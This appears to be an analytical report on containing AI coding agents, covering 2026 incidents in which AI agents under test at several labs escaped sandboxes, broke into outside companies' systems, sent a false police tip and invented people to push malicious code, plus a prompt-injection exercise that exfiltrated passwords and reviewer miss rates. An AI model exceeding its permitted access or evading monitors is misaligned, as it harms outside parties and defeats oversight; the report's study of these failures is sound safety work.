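A steady revert rate could hide a large increase in the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes a year and reverts 2% of them. Weaker review then raises the chance that a change causes a $5 million disaster from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000. The revert rate stays at about 2%, but the expected loss from disasters rises from $1 million to $5 million a year.

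Even if the company reverted every disastrous change, its yearly total of reverts would rise by less than one on average, while chance alone would typically move it by about 45. The company would also have a 37% chance of having no disaster that year, and its managers could then easily conclude that the lighter review had done no harm.

Some serious faults take months to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix Microsoft released in July 2026 with a bug that could make servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage of Outlook and Teams on 13 November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with that outage, but an AI-written fault could stay hidden in the same way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November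 2025, so when the data ended, much of that code had been in use for less than six months.

Other disasters never appear in revert counts. Kiro acted directly on a live system, so there may have been no pull request to revert. Reverting code also doesn't restore deleted data.

Automated tools may find some rare faults without taking up reviewers' time. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes a technique from AWS that combines AI with mathematical reasoning to find "one-in-a-million bugs" in open-source software. The technique would not solve the problem of an agent having too much access.

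A company could test whether its review would stop a serious fault by planting known faults in a random sample of changes and, before the code went live, removing any that reviewers missed. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested permission prompts in much the same way. With 200 planted faults, the company could estimate the share its reviewers catch to within about seven percentage points, without waiting for an outage.

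## AI laboratories whose test environments were not sealed

AI laboratories test whether their agents could do serious damage, so they know the risk better than almost anyone. Yet in 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and companies outside the test. In each case, the test lacked a safeguard that the testers already used elsewhere or could have added with a simple check.

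All three organisations were running cybersecurity evaluations, which give an agent a hacking challenge, such as retrieving a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Testers switch off the filters that normally stop a model from hacking to find out the most it can do. The sandbox and live monitoring are then the main protection for people outside the test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

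In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test they were taking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal software supply service that was connected to the internet. The agents got out through flaws in this service that OpenAI had not known about.

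OpenAI also didn't monitor the agents' reasoning during these evaluations, although it had AI monitors that read what agents write as they work, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well the earlier monitors would have done, because OpenAI had since used hindsight to improve them.

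OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, a team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next incident did not grasp how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
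- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software service, OpenAI opened a security incident. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and by 8 July agents were online again.
- On 19 July, another alert finally led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs.

Discovery therefore came almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access and ten days after the first attack on an outside system. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's final alert.

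The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user's account at another service.

Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

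GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, and OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

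### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found six in which its model Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All six took place in environments built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Neither company knew that a misunderstanding between them had left Claude with access.

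In the most serious case, Claude reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious code that Claude published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The search found the incidents in a day, but the earliest dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe.

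Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The rate among runs with a working internet connection must be higher if some runs were properly sealed. Even so, the harmful runs were rare enough for spot checks to miss. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

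Checking the connection before each evaluation would have taken much less work than reading transcripts, and would probably have exposed the mistake before any agent started work. Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to make this check. It also asks them to seal the sandbox by default, confirm that the challenge is solvable, tell the agent what is off limits and monitor each run live. Anthropic paused its own cybersecurity evaluations until it had a program that could block an escape attempt and alert a person.

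### AISI's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

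One agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

Agents went beyond the test and took unauthorised action against the outside world in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five, and the tenth was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a few monitored trial runs with Mythos 5 on this task would probably have revealed the behaviour.

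AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cybersecurity ones. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of leaving it on by default. AISI is also adding live monitoring. It is checking that tasks can be solved as intended, because some of its prompts had led agents to the wrong conclusion that this was impossible.

Meta has disclosed a similar case, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. A testing error gave one of its models internet access, and the model exploited a weakness at another company.

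### The cost of going offline

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a wider set of less serious cases. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or access key, and got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

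Claude had sent invented information to one of the forms, a police department's tip line. Anthropic also cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

There seems to be no public figure for how much this decision hinders testing, but the kinds of test it affects give some idea. It changes little for most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, which were already supposed to run offline. It hinders tests of web research far more. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes one that measures how well a model finds obscure information online. Without the live web, Anthropic has to postpone such a test or build a saved copy of the relevant websites. A saved copy could make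 the results more reliable, because answers to the test have leaked onto the web, where a model can find them.

Testing offline also makes it harder to learn how an agent would behave on the real internet. Anthropic discovered the false police tip only because Claude had been able to send it. When the company recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to real systems.

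This loss of realism may matter less than it seems. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results considerably. A missing internet connection might therefore do little harm to a test unless it misleads the agent about the test's purpose.

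The delay is just as hard to quantify. In July, OpenAI said that some of its new controls would slow its research, according to TechCentral.ie, and in August it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI had paused training, a much bigger step than taking evaluations offline. For Anthropic, the delay depends mainly on how long it takes to prove that the monitoring works. That could be difficult, because one type of monitor Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real. The monitors that block actions live did better.

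### Haste, contractors, realism and error

These organisations all knew that agents might behave dangerously, since they were testing for it. Outsiders bore most of the losses, as in the Change Healthcare breach, and this externality may have weakened the organisations' incentive to prevent them. But the incentive was much the same in every case, so it does not explain why the safeguards failed in different ways.

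**Competitive haste** may explain why OpenAI kept an evaluation running after an alert and resumed testing within days of a security incident. But staff who had misunderstood the problem might have done the same, and OpenAI says its leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing. The best evidence of haste at Anthropic is that, by spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

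Anthropic also slowed down for safety before the incidents. In April it froze changes to those environments for about a month, and around the same time it began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by contractors. AISI had no live monitoring either, even though it doesn't sell AI, which is further evidence that haste isn't the whole explanation. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither company has stopped development, so the pressure to hurry remains.

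Unclear responsibility is an explanation that applies mainly to Anthropic and Irregular. Each company could have checked the connection, and neither did. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* recommends naming one person who must certify that a sandbox is isolated, which would probably have helped here. OpenAI and AISI ran their own environments, so sharing responsibility with a contractor can't explain their failures. OpenAI did have a similar problem internally, since one team saw a warning in May that did not affect the response in July.

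AISI left the internet on, and all three organisations switched off filters, to make their tests realistic. Realism does not explain the lack of monitoring well, because a monitor can read an agent's actions without changing what the agent sees. A monitor that stops a run would cut some tests short, but mostly ones where the agent had already left the exercise. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as reasonable but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running.

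That leaves plain error, which accounts for Irregular's open connection and AISI's faulty prompts. Some mistakes are close to certain in well over 100,000 runs, so it matters more whether one mistake is enough to cause harm. It was enough at Anthropic, which admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, it concluded that Claude had also disregarded evidence that its targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents.

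### Drifting standards and unavoidable accidents

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time the shuttle had come back safely, so they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and carried on. In Vaughan's account, their idea of what was normal had shifted a little with each flight, so they did not think they were breaking the rules.

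The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied this idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025). He argued that companies let agents take consequential actions even though models don't reliably follow instructions, particularly when an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Willison shared the worry and wondered whether anyone would care until an attack caused real economic harm.

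People in the laboratory experiments also grew careless after harmless rounds, but an organisation that has been lucky can make its careless practice standard. New staff then follow the practice without knowing how little evidence supported it.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, put more of the blame on complexity. Writing in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that in some systems small failures combine in unforeseen ways, too quickly for operators to intervene. He called the results "normal accidents" because even flawless management could not prevent them all, and suggested that society might redesign or abandon such systems. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, applies the theory to the Hugging Face incident but draws a milder conclusion. It argues that society can accept some accidents if redesign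 would cost more, and should get better at responding to them. But Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's risk was acceptable.

The published facts can help distinguish between the two theories. If standards drifted, there should be evidence that people saw earlier warnings and came to accept them. If complexity was to blame, no simple safeguard would have been enough.

OpenAI's case partly fits both Perrow's theory and Vaughan's. Perrow's fits the escape itself, in which agents combined several unknown flaws and linked test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. It fits the following weeks less well, because monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere would probably have caught the agents in time. The decision to continue on 27 June looks more like Vaughan's account. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) adds support for that account, citing OpenAI as saying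 that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Like the shuttle's safe returns, those tests may have made a weak barrier look strong. But drift requires people to understand a warning and accept it anyway, and OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't understand the warning they had.

Unclear responsibility and plain error explain Anthropic's four incidents better than either theory. Neither theory fits well because an open connection is a simple fault that a simple check could have found, and there is no published evidence that anyone saw it and left it open.

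AISI's case is the closest to normalization of deviance. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The match is imperfect, because AISI doesn't describe any earlier misbehaviour that it had learned to tolerate. Its standard stayed the same while the agents became more dangerous. Reviewing the standard with each new model would address that, but a rule against relaxing it would not.

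The October cases are harder to classify because Anthropic didn't publish how many there were or how often they occurred. But its response was the opposite of what happened before Challenger. Anthropic treated a series of nearly harmless incidents as a reason to stop, and made restoring internet access conditional on proof that the monitoring works, not on a period without further incidents.

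## Coding tools that made isolation or automated review the default

AISI's agents had internet access because its cybersecurity evaluations left the connection on by default. Several companies have changed the defaults in their coding tools so that users get a sandbox or automated review without choosing it. This should help people who skip a safeguard because they have never considered it, which was true of most people in Prasakis's survey who had never used a sandbox. It helps much less if the safeguard gets in people's way, because they can switch it off.

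### The starting settings of six tools

Codex, Cursor and the code editor Zed turn on a sandbox by default. The sandbox is optional in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot.

| Tool | Sandbox | Can a command run outside it? | Who reviews actions by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Yes, the tool offers to rerun it | The user |
| Cursor | On | Yes, the tool offers to rerun it | A second AI model |
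| Zed | On | The agent can ask for specific extra access | The user |
| Claude Code | Optional | Yes, with approval | A second AI model |
| Gemini CLI | Optional | Unclear | The user |
| Copilot | Optional | Unclear | The user |

The entries for Gemini CLI and Copilot come from a comparison by Zhong and colleagues, and Google and GitHub may have changed their settings since.

In Codex, a command can normally change files only in the project folder and temporary folders, and it can't reach the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If a command needs more access, Codex asks the user. Users can turn on an automated reviewer to handle these requests instead.

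Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes up to three checks on each command. A command on the user's list of trusted commands runs immediately. Other commands run in the sandbox if they can, and an AI model reviews the rest. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) shows that this process had become the default by June 2026. It also records the documentation's warning that the list and the AI reviewer are not hard security boundaries.

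Claude Code relies on automated review alone by default, which can miss an attack when someone has fooled the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in which a researcher sent an employee a harmless-looking prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's routine steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a reviewer that checks whether the user asked for an action would miss this attack, and that only limits on file and network access would reliably stop it.

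A default sandbox can also cover less than users assume. Zed warns that its sandbox doesn't restrict the agent's own editing tool or outside agents that people connect to the editor. An agent could also write harmful code into the project that the developer later runs outside the sandbox.

### Why people switch a sandbox off

Ordinary development work often needs something a sandbox blocks, such as downloading a package. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. At that rate, an agent would stop about 14 times in a 200-action session to ask for permission and wait for an answer.

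These interruptions affect 7% of actions. Users can end them by choosing Codex's bypass mode, called Full Access, but this removes the sandbox from every action, including the 9,280 that caused no interruption.

Others keep the sandbox but allow broad exceptions to it. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself in bypass mode.

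Cursor met similar resistance. In *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist* (2025), a user complained days after a new version came out that the sandbox "struggles and fails simple commands", and the reply explained how to restore the old setting. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, but 41 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues studied involved a sandbox that was too strict for the work or too loose to prevent the harm.

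### What lowered the cost

A sandbox can save time if it replaces permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, because the agent can run most commands inside it without asking. A user who would otherwise answer 200 prompts a day would answer 32. At eight seconds per prompt, as in Yan's experiment, that would save about 22 minutes a day, far more than the two minutes the sandbox adds in the opening example.

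Avoiding prompts is the kind of everyday reward that made the contact-tracing app popular in the nursing home. But users who already run the agent in bypass mode get no prompts, so for them the sandbox is still only an inconvenience.

OpenAI reduced the remaining interruptions with automated review. In its snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Answering all 720 requests by hand would have taken a user about an hour and a half, while answering only those three would have taken less than half a minute.

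These are the companies' own measurements of products they sell. They are good evidence that interruptions fell, since prompts are easy to count. They are weak evidence about safety, because OpenAI didn't report how many of the 713 approved requests the reviewer should have refused, or whether all seven refusals were right. If all seven were right and the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous requests, it would have let through about one dangerous action in every 13,000 actions.

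### Claude Code's change of default

Anthropic introduced automated review, which it calls auto mode, as an optional preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team subscriptions.

The change was automatic only for people who had never chosen a setting. Those who had chosen one kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once about switching. Team administrators could set a different default or turn automated review off, and any user could return to manual approval by pressing two keys.

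The new default therefore mostly moved people from manual approval to automated review. It did less for people who usually worked in bypass mode, since they could dismiss one question and carry on. They were among those with the most to gain from automated review, because they had almost no other checks. Claude Code keeps one safeguard even in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. It still asks before certain dangerous deletions, such as wiping the user's home folder, unless the user turns that off too. Because this prompt appears so rarely, it takes users almost no time, and they may be more likely to read it.

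Anthropic also removed a small charge that had made the safer setting cost more than bypass mode on every task. The reviewing model's computing time had counted towards customers' usage. Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for it a week before the change. Large organisations and customers who pay by usage were charged until 19 September, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website. It's unclear how many people the charge had put off.

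Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through cloud providers at first had to opt in to automated review. By late September it was on by default for them too, according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also start new sessions with automated review on individual and Team plans, and promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

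Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted automated review, users shipped about 25% more pull requests. This figure predates the change of default, so it describes people who had chosen automated review or whose employers had chosen it for them. They may already have been heavier users. More pull requests also mean more code for colleagues to check. The invented team with 400 changes a month would have 500, and its senior engineers would spend 167 hours a month reviewing them instead of 133, which would offset some of the time saved on prompts.

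Changing a default can also override a choice the user has already made. In *Run mode not respected*, a Cursor user who had chosen to personally approve every command not on a trusted list complained about a ticked box in a permission prompt. Accepting one command with the box ticked switched all the user's future work to automated review. A default that is safer for people who never read prompts can be less safe for people who do.

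### What automated review misses

Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A fast model first flags anything that might be dangerous, including 8.5% of harmless actions. The reviewer then considers the flagged actions more carefully, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but also lets more dangerous actions through. The two companies have published these miss rates:

| Test | Reviewer | Share missed |
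|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Claude Code | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Claude Code | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the 1,053-person study | Claude Code | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research | Claude Code | 7% |
| Invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Codex | 9.7% |
| Invented attacks through hidden instructions | Codex | 0.7% |

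The rates differ mostly because the tests differ, so they don't show which product is safer. The 17% rate may best reflect ordinary accidents, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 0.7% rate covers only three types of attack. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the share missed rose to 9.8%, although OpenAI says most of the extra misses were not serious.

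Anthropic found that when its automated reviewer wrongly allowed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A better model may make this mistake less often, but some requests are ambiguous to people too.

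The reviewer might have helped at PocketOS. Anthropic's examples of what it should block include an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other access keys. PocketOS's agent did much the same before it deleted the database.

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test attacks through hidden instructions. With automated review, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded, compared with 5.8% against Codex with its own reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models in bypass mode, so the test is better evidence about the models than about Claude Code's reviewer. The safer mode made a clearer difference in Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded with Full Access, though OpenAI had released a newer reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

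Refusals in real use are harder to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one refusal, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause a refusal in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 harmless actions. Gusto would have to check a sample of the refusals to estimate how many prevented harm.

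### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan's full experiment, which had 113 participants, compared this with two other approaches. One group approved every action, another wrote rules, and a third had an AI model that approved some actions and passed the rest to the person.

| | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
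|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with doubtful cases going to the person | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because people mostly told the agent to ask first and then approved its requests. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule. The 16 "never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 actions without prompting anyone.

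The gap between rules and full manual approval is fairly convincing, but the one between rules and automated review is less so because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The experiment doesn't show that automated review works badly either. The model asked the person about all seven actions that went beyond the task, and about three that the task required. People then approved 46% of the unwanted ones. If the model had refused everything it was unsure about, it would have blocked all seven, along with the three useful ones. Claude Code's reviewer is closer to that design, since it refuses an action and lets the agent look for another way. It goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

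Companies that make coding tools can also write the "never" rules themselves. Claude Code's reviewer is meant to never approve sending secrets outside, even if the user asks. The user would have to run the command personally or switch out of automated review. Only 1.1% of the settings files that UpGuard collected forbade anything, so a few built-in prohibitions would probably protect more people than a better page for writing rules.

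### Changes that users can undo

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, avoids the need to predict whether a command is harmful. It works in four steps:

- The agent's commands run on a layer above the real files. If the agent edits a file, YoloFS changes a copy, and if the agent deletes one, YoloFS only records the deletion.
- After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists what changed. The agent can compare the list with what it meant to do and return to an earlier snapshot.
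- If a command tries to read something sensitive, YoloFS stops it and asks the user about that particular file. This step has to come first, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.
- At the end, the user sees all the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

If an agent built a project that contained a malicious package, an ordinary permission prompt would show only a routine build command. YoloFS would show the user a request to read a private login key, which is much easier to recognise as wrong.

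YoloFS also protects the project folder, which an ordinary sandbox leaves open to the agent. Developers often rely on Git for this, but Git tracks only the files they have added to it, and an agent can delete Git's records along with the rest of the folder.

The evidence for YoloFS comes mainly from the people who built it. The test of hidden damage had only 11 tasks, and people in a hurry might accept the final list of changes as carelessly as they approve prompts. YoloFS also runs only on Linux. Still, it moves review to the end of a session, and one review then is easier to do properly than 200 decisions along the way.

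### Safeguards that users cannot switch off

Users can change a default setting unless their employer enforces it, as OpenAI does with its own staff (OpenAI, 2026). Administrators require Codex to run in a sandbox, and employees can't override this. Administrators also list which websites Codex may and may not contact, and unfamiliar sites need approval. Automated review handles requests to leave the sandbox.

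Pairing a mandatory sandbox with quick exceptions makes sense, because the 7% of actions that need to leave the sandbox would otherwise be held up, and people might move their work to a tool their employer doesn't control. The example shows that a company can require a sandbox and still get work done. OpenAI hasn't published its losses before and after the rule, so the example doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevents.

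Anthropic made isolation compulsory in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine that can see only the folders the user has selected. Anthropic reasoned that office workers can't be expected to judge commands, so asking for their approval would be a poor safeguard. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so nothing worked if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside, but still runs the agent's code inside. People still get most of the protection, and a fault in the safeguard no longer stops all their work.

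### Whether safer defaults lead to riskier work

People may respond to a safer tool by trusting it with more, and Anthropic's account suggests this is happening. The company writes that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It says better safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage one failure could do keeps growing.

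In the opening example, the sandbox reduces the expected loss from $25 a day to $5. If the developer then gives the agent access to systems worth five times as much, the expected loss returns to $25. Losses would be rarer than without the sandbox, but each would cost $2.5 million instead of $500,000. A loss that size could ruin a small company, though a large one might not mind the difference. Harmless periods would also last longer on average, making it even harder to learn about the risk from experience.

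Longer unattended runs have a similar effect. Anthropic promotes automated review partly because it lets agents work for hours without interruption, and the self-driving company Nuro uses it for research agents that run overnight. If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, an agent that attempts about six times as many will carry out as many as it did without a reviewer.

A company may reasonably let the expected loss return to its old level if an agent with more access does work worth an extra $100 a day. The trade is worse for customers who would bear part of the loss and get none of the benefit.

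Anthropic is well placed to measure how much the new default changes people's behaviour, because Individual and Team users got it in mid-August and Enterprise users got it some weeks later. For the weeks in between, Anthropic could compare changes in how long each group left agents running, how often they gave agents access to live systems, and how many serious losses followed. The groups differ in many ways, but each group's behaviour before August would provide a baseline.

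## Insurers and lawmakers who put a price on the rare loss

A company that wants to give an agent more access could learn what the extra risk costs by asking for an insurance quote. An insurer charges a premium every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, and can charge less to customers who use a sandbox. The company then sees the saving on every bill, much as the charges in the laboratory experiments made reckless choices less attractive every time.

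Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a pricing formula for agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance, and the co-authors include staff of insurers and AI companies. In simplified form, the formula is:

premium = (size of loss × probability × amount of use × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

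The adjustments reflect the customer's safeguards, its industry and the risk of many claims at once.

In the opening sandbox example, the expected loss is $6,000 a year per developer without the sandbox and $1,200 with it. The table assumes the insurer keeps a quarter of the premium for costs and profit.

| Yearly cost per developer | No sandbox | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $8,000 | $1,600 |
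| Developer's time | $0 | $800 |
| Total | $8,000 | $2,400 |

A discount can justify the sandbox even if it is smaller than the full reduction in risk. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security and that nuclear insurers have varied their prices by up to about 40% based on safety. A 25% discount here would be worth $2,000, more than the $800 of developer time. But the company gets the discount while the developer spends the two minutes, so the company still has to make sure developers use the sandbox.

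### Checking the safeguard and estimating the loss

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose the insurer can't tell who uses a sandbox, so it charges everyone the same. A fully insured firm then saves $800 by skipping the sandbox and loses nothing. If every firm does this, the premium settles at $8,000, and each firm pays $5,600 more per developer than it would if the insurer could check.

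Insurers often respond with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. If the sandbox makes losses rarer but not smaller, the deductible has to exceed about $83,000 before the sandbox is worth its cost to the firm. Even a deductible that large is a rare loss, so people who ignore rare losses may ignore it too. A discount on the premium avoids this problem because the firm gets it whether or not a loss occurs.

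A yearly questionnaire is a poor check, since a developer can switch off the sandbox the day after the company returns the form. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI companies could send insurers data on which safeguards customers have turned on, much as some car insurers collect driving data. Makers of coding tools could report the share of sessions run in a sandbox, although customers might object to the monitoring.

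The insurer also has to estimate the loss without a history of claims. Xu and colleagues would base prices on records of what a customer's agents do. Trout and colleagues would add deliberate attacks to find how bad a failure could get and simulated work to find how often failures occur. If an agent completed about 60,000 simulated working days without a disaster, the insurer could be 95% confident that the daily risk was below 1 in 20,000. The insurer can run such a test on software but would have to repeat it for each new model, and the simulation may leave out surprises such as PocketOS's forgotten token.

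Insurers have done well at pricing a new danger before. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious nuclear incident per 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right. A government report had put the figure at one per 20,000. But reactors changed much more slowly than AI models do, so an estimate stayed useful for longer.

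### Many claims at once

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 of these developers who don't use sandboxes and collects $8 million a year in premiums. It can expect about 12 losses a year, costing $6 million in total. If the losses are independent, it would have more than 20 in only about one year in 100.

Now suppose the whole risk comes from faults in one popular model, and each fault hits half the developers at once, costing the insurer $250 million. If this happens once in 42 years on average, the expected loss is still $6 million a year, but paying for one fault takes 31 years of premiums. The insurer also has a 78% chance of no claims in its first ten years. It could easily conclude that it was charging too much, just as a developer might conclude the sandbox was unnecessary.

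Losses from agents could be correlated, because three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. One flawed AI system can also produce thousands of claims at a single customer. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that passes an entire run of defective products.

Insurers currently limit this risk by capping what they pay and excluding failures that start in the underlying model. This exclusion protects the insurer but can be hard to apply. After the PocketOS deletion, an insurer would have had to work out how much of the loss came from Claude's decision, Cursor's missing prompt, Crane's token and Railway's immediate deletion. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion is effectively unenforceable without detailed logs.

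### Exclusions for AI

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers could end up covering its mistakes without having charged for the risk. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was still in such policies in March 2026.

Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them:

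- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under policies for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content, including code, so the definition includes coding agents.

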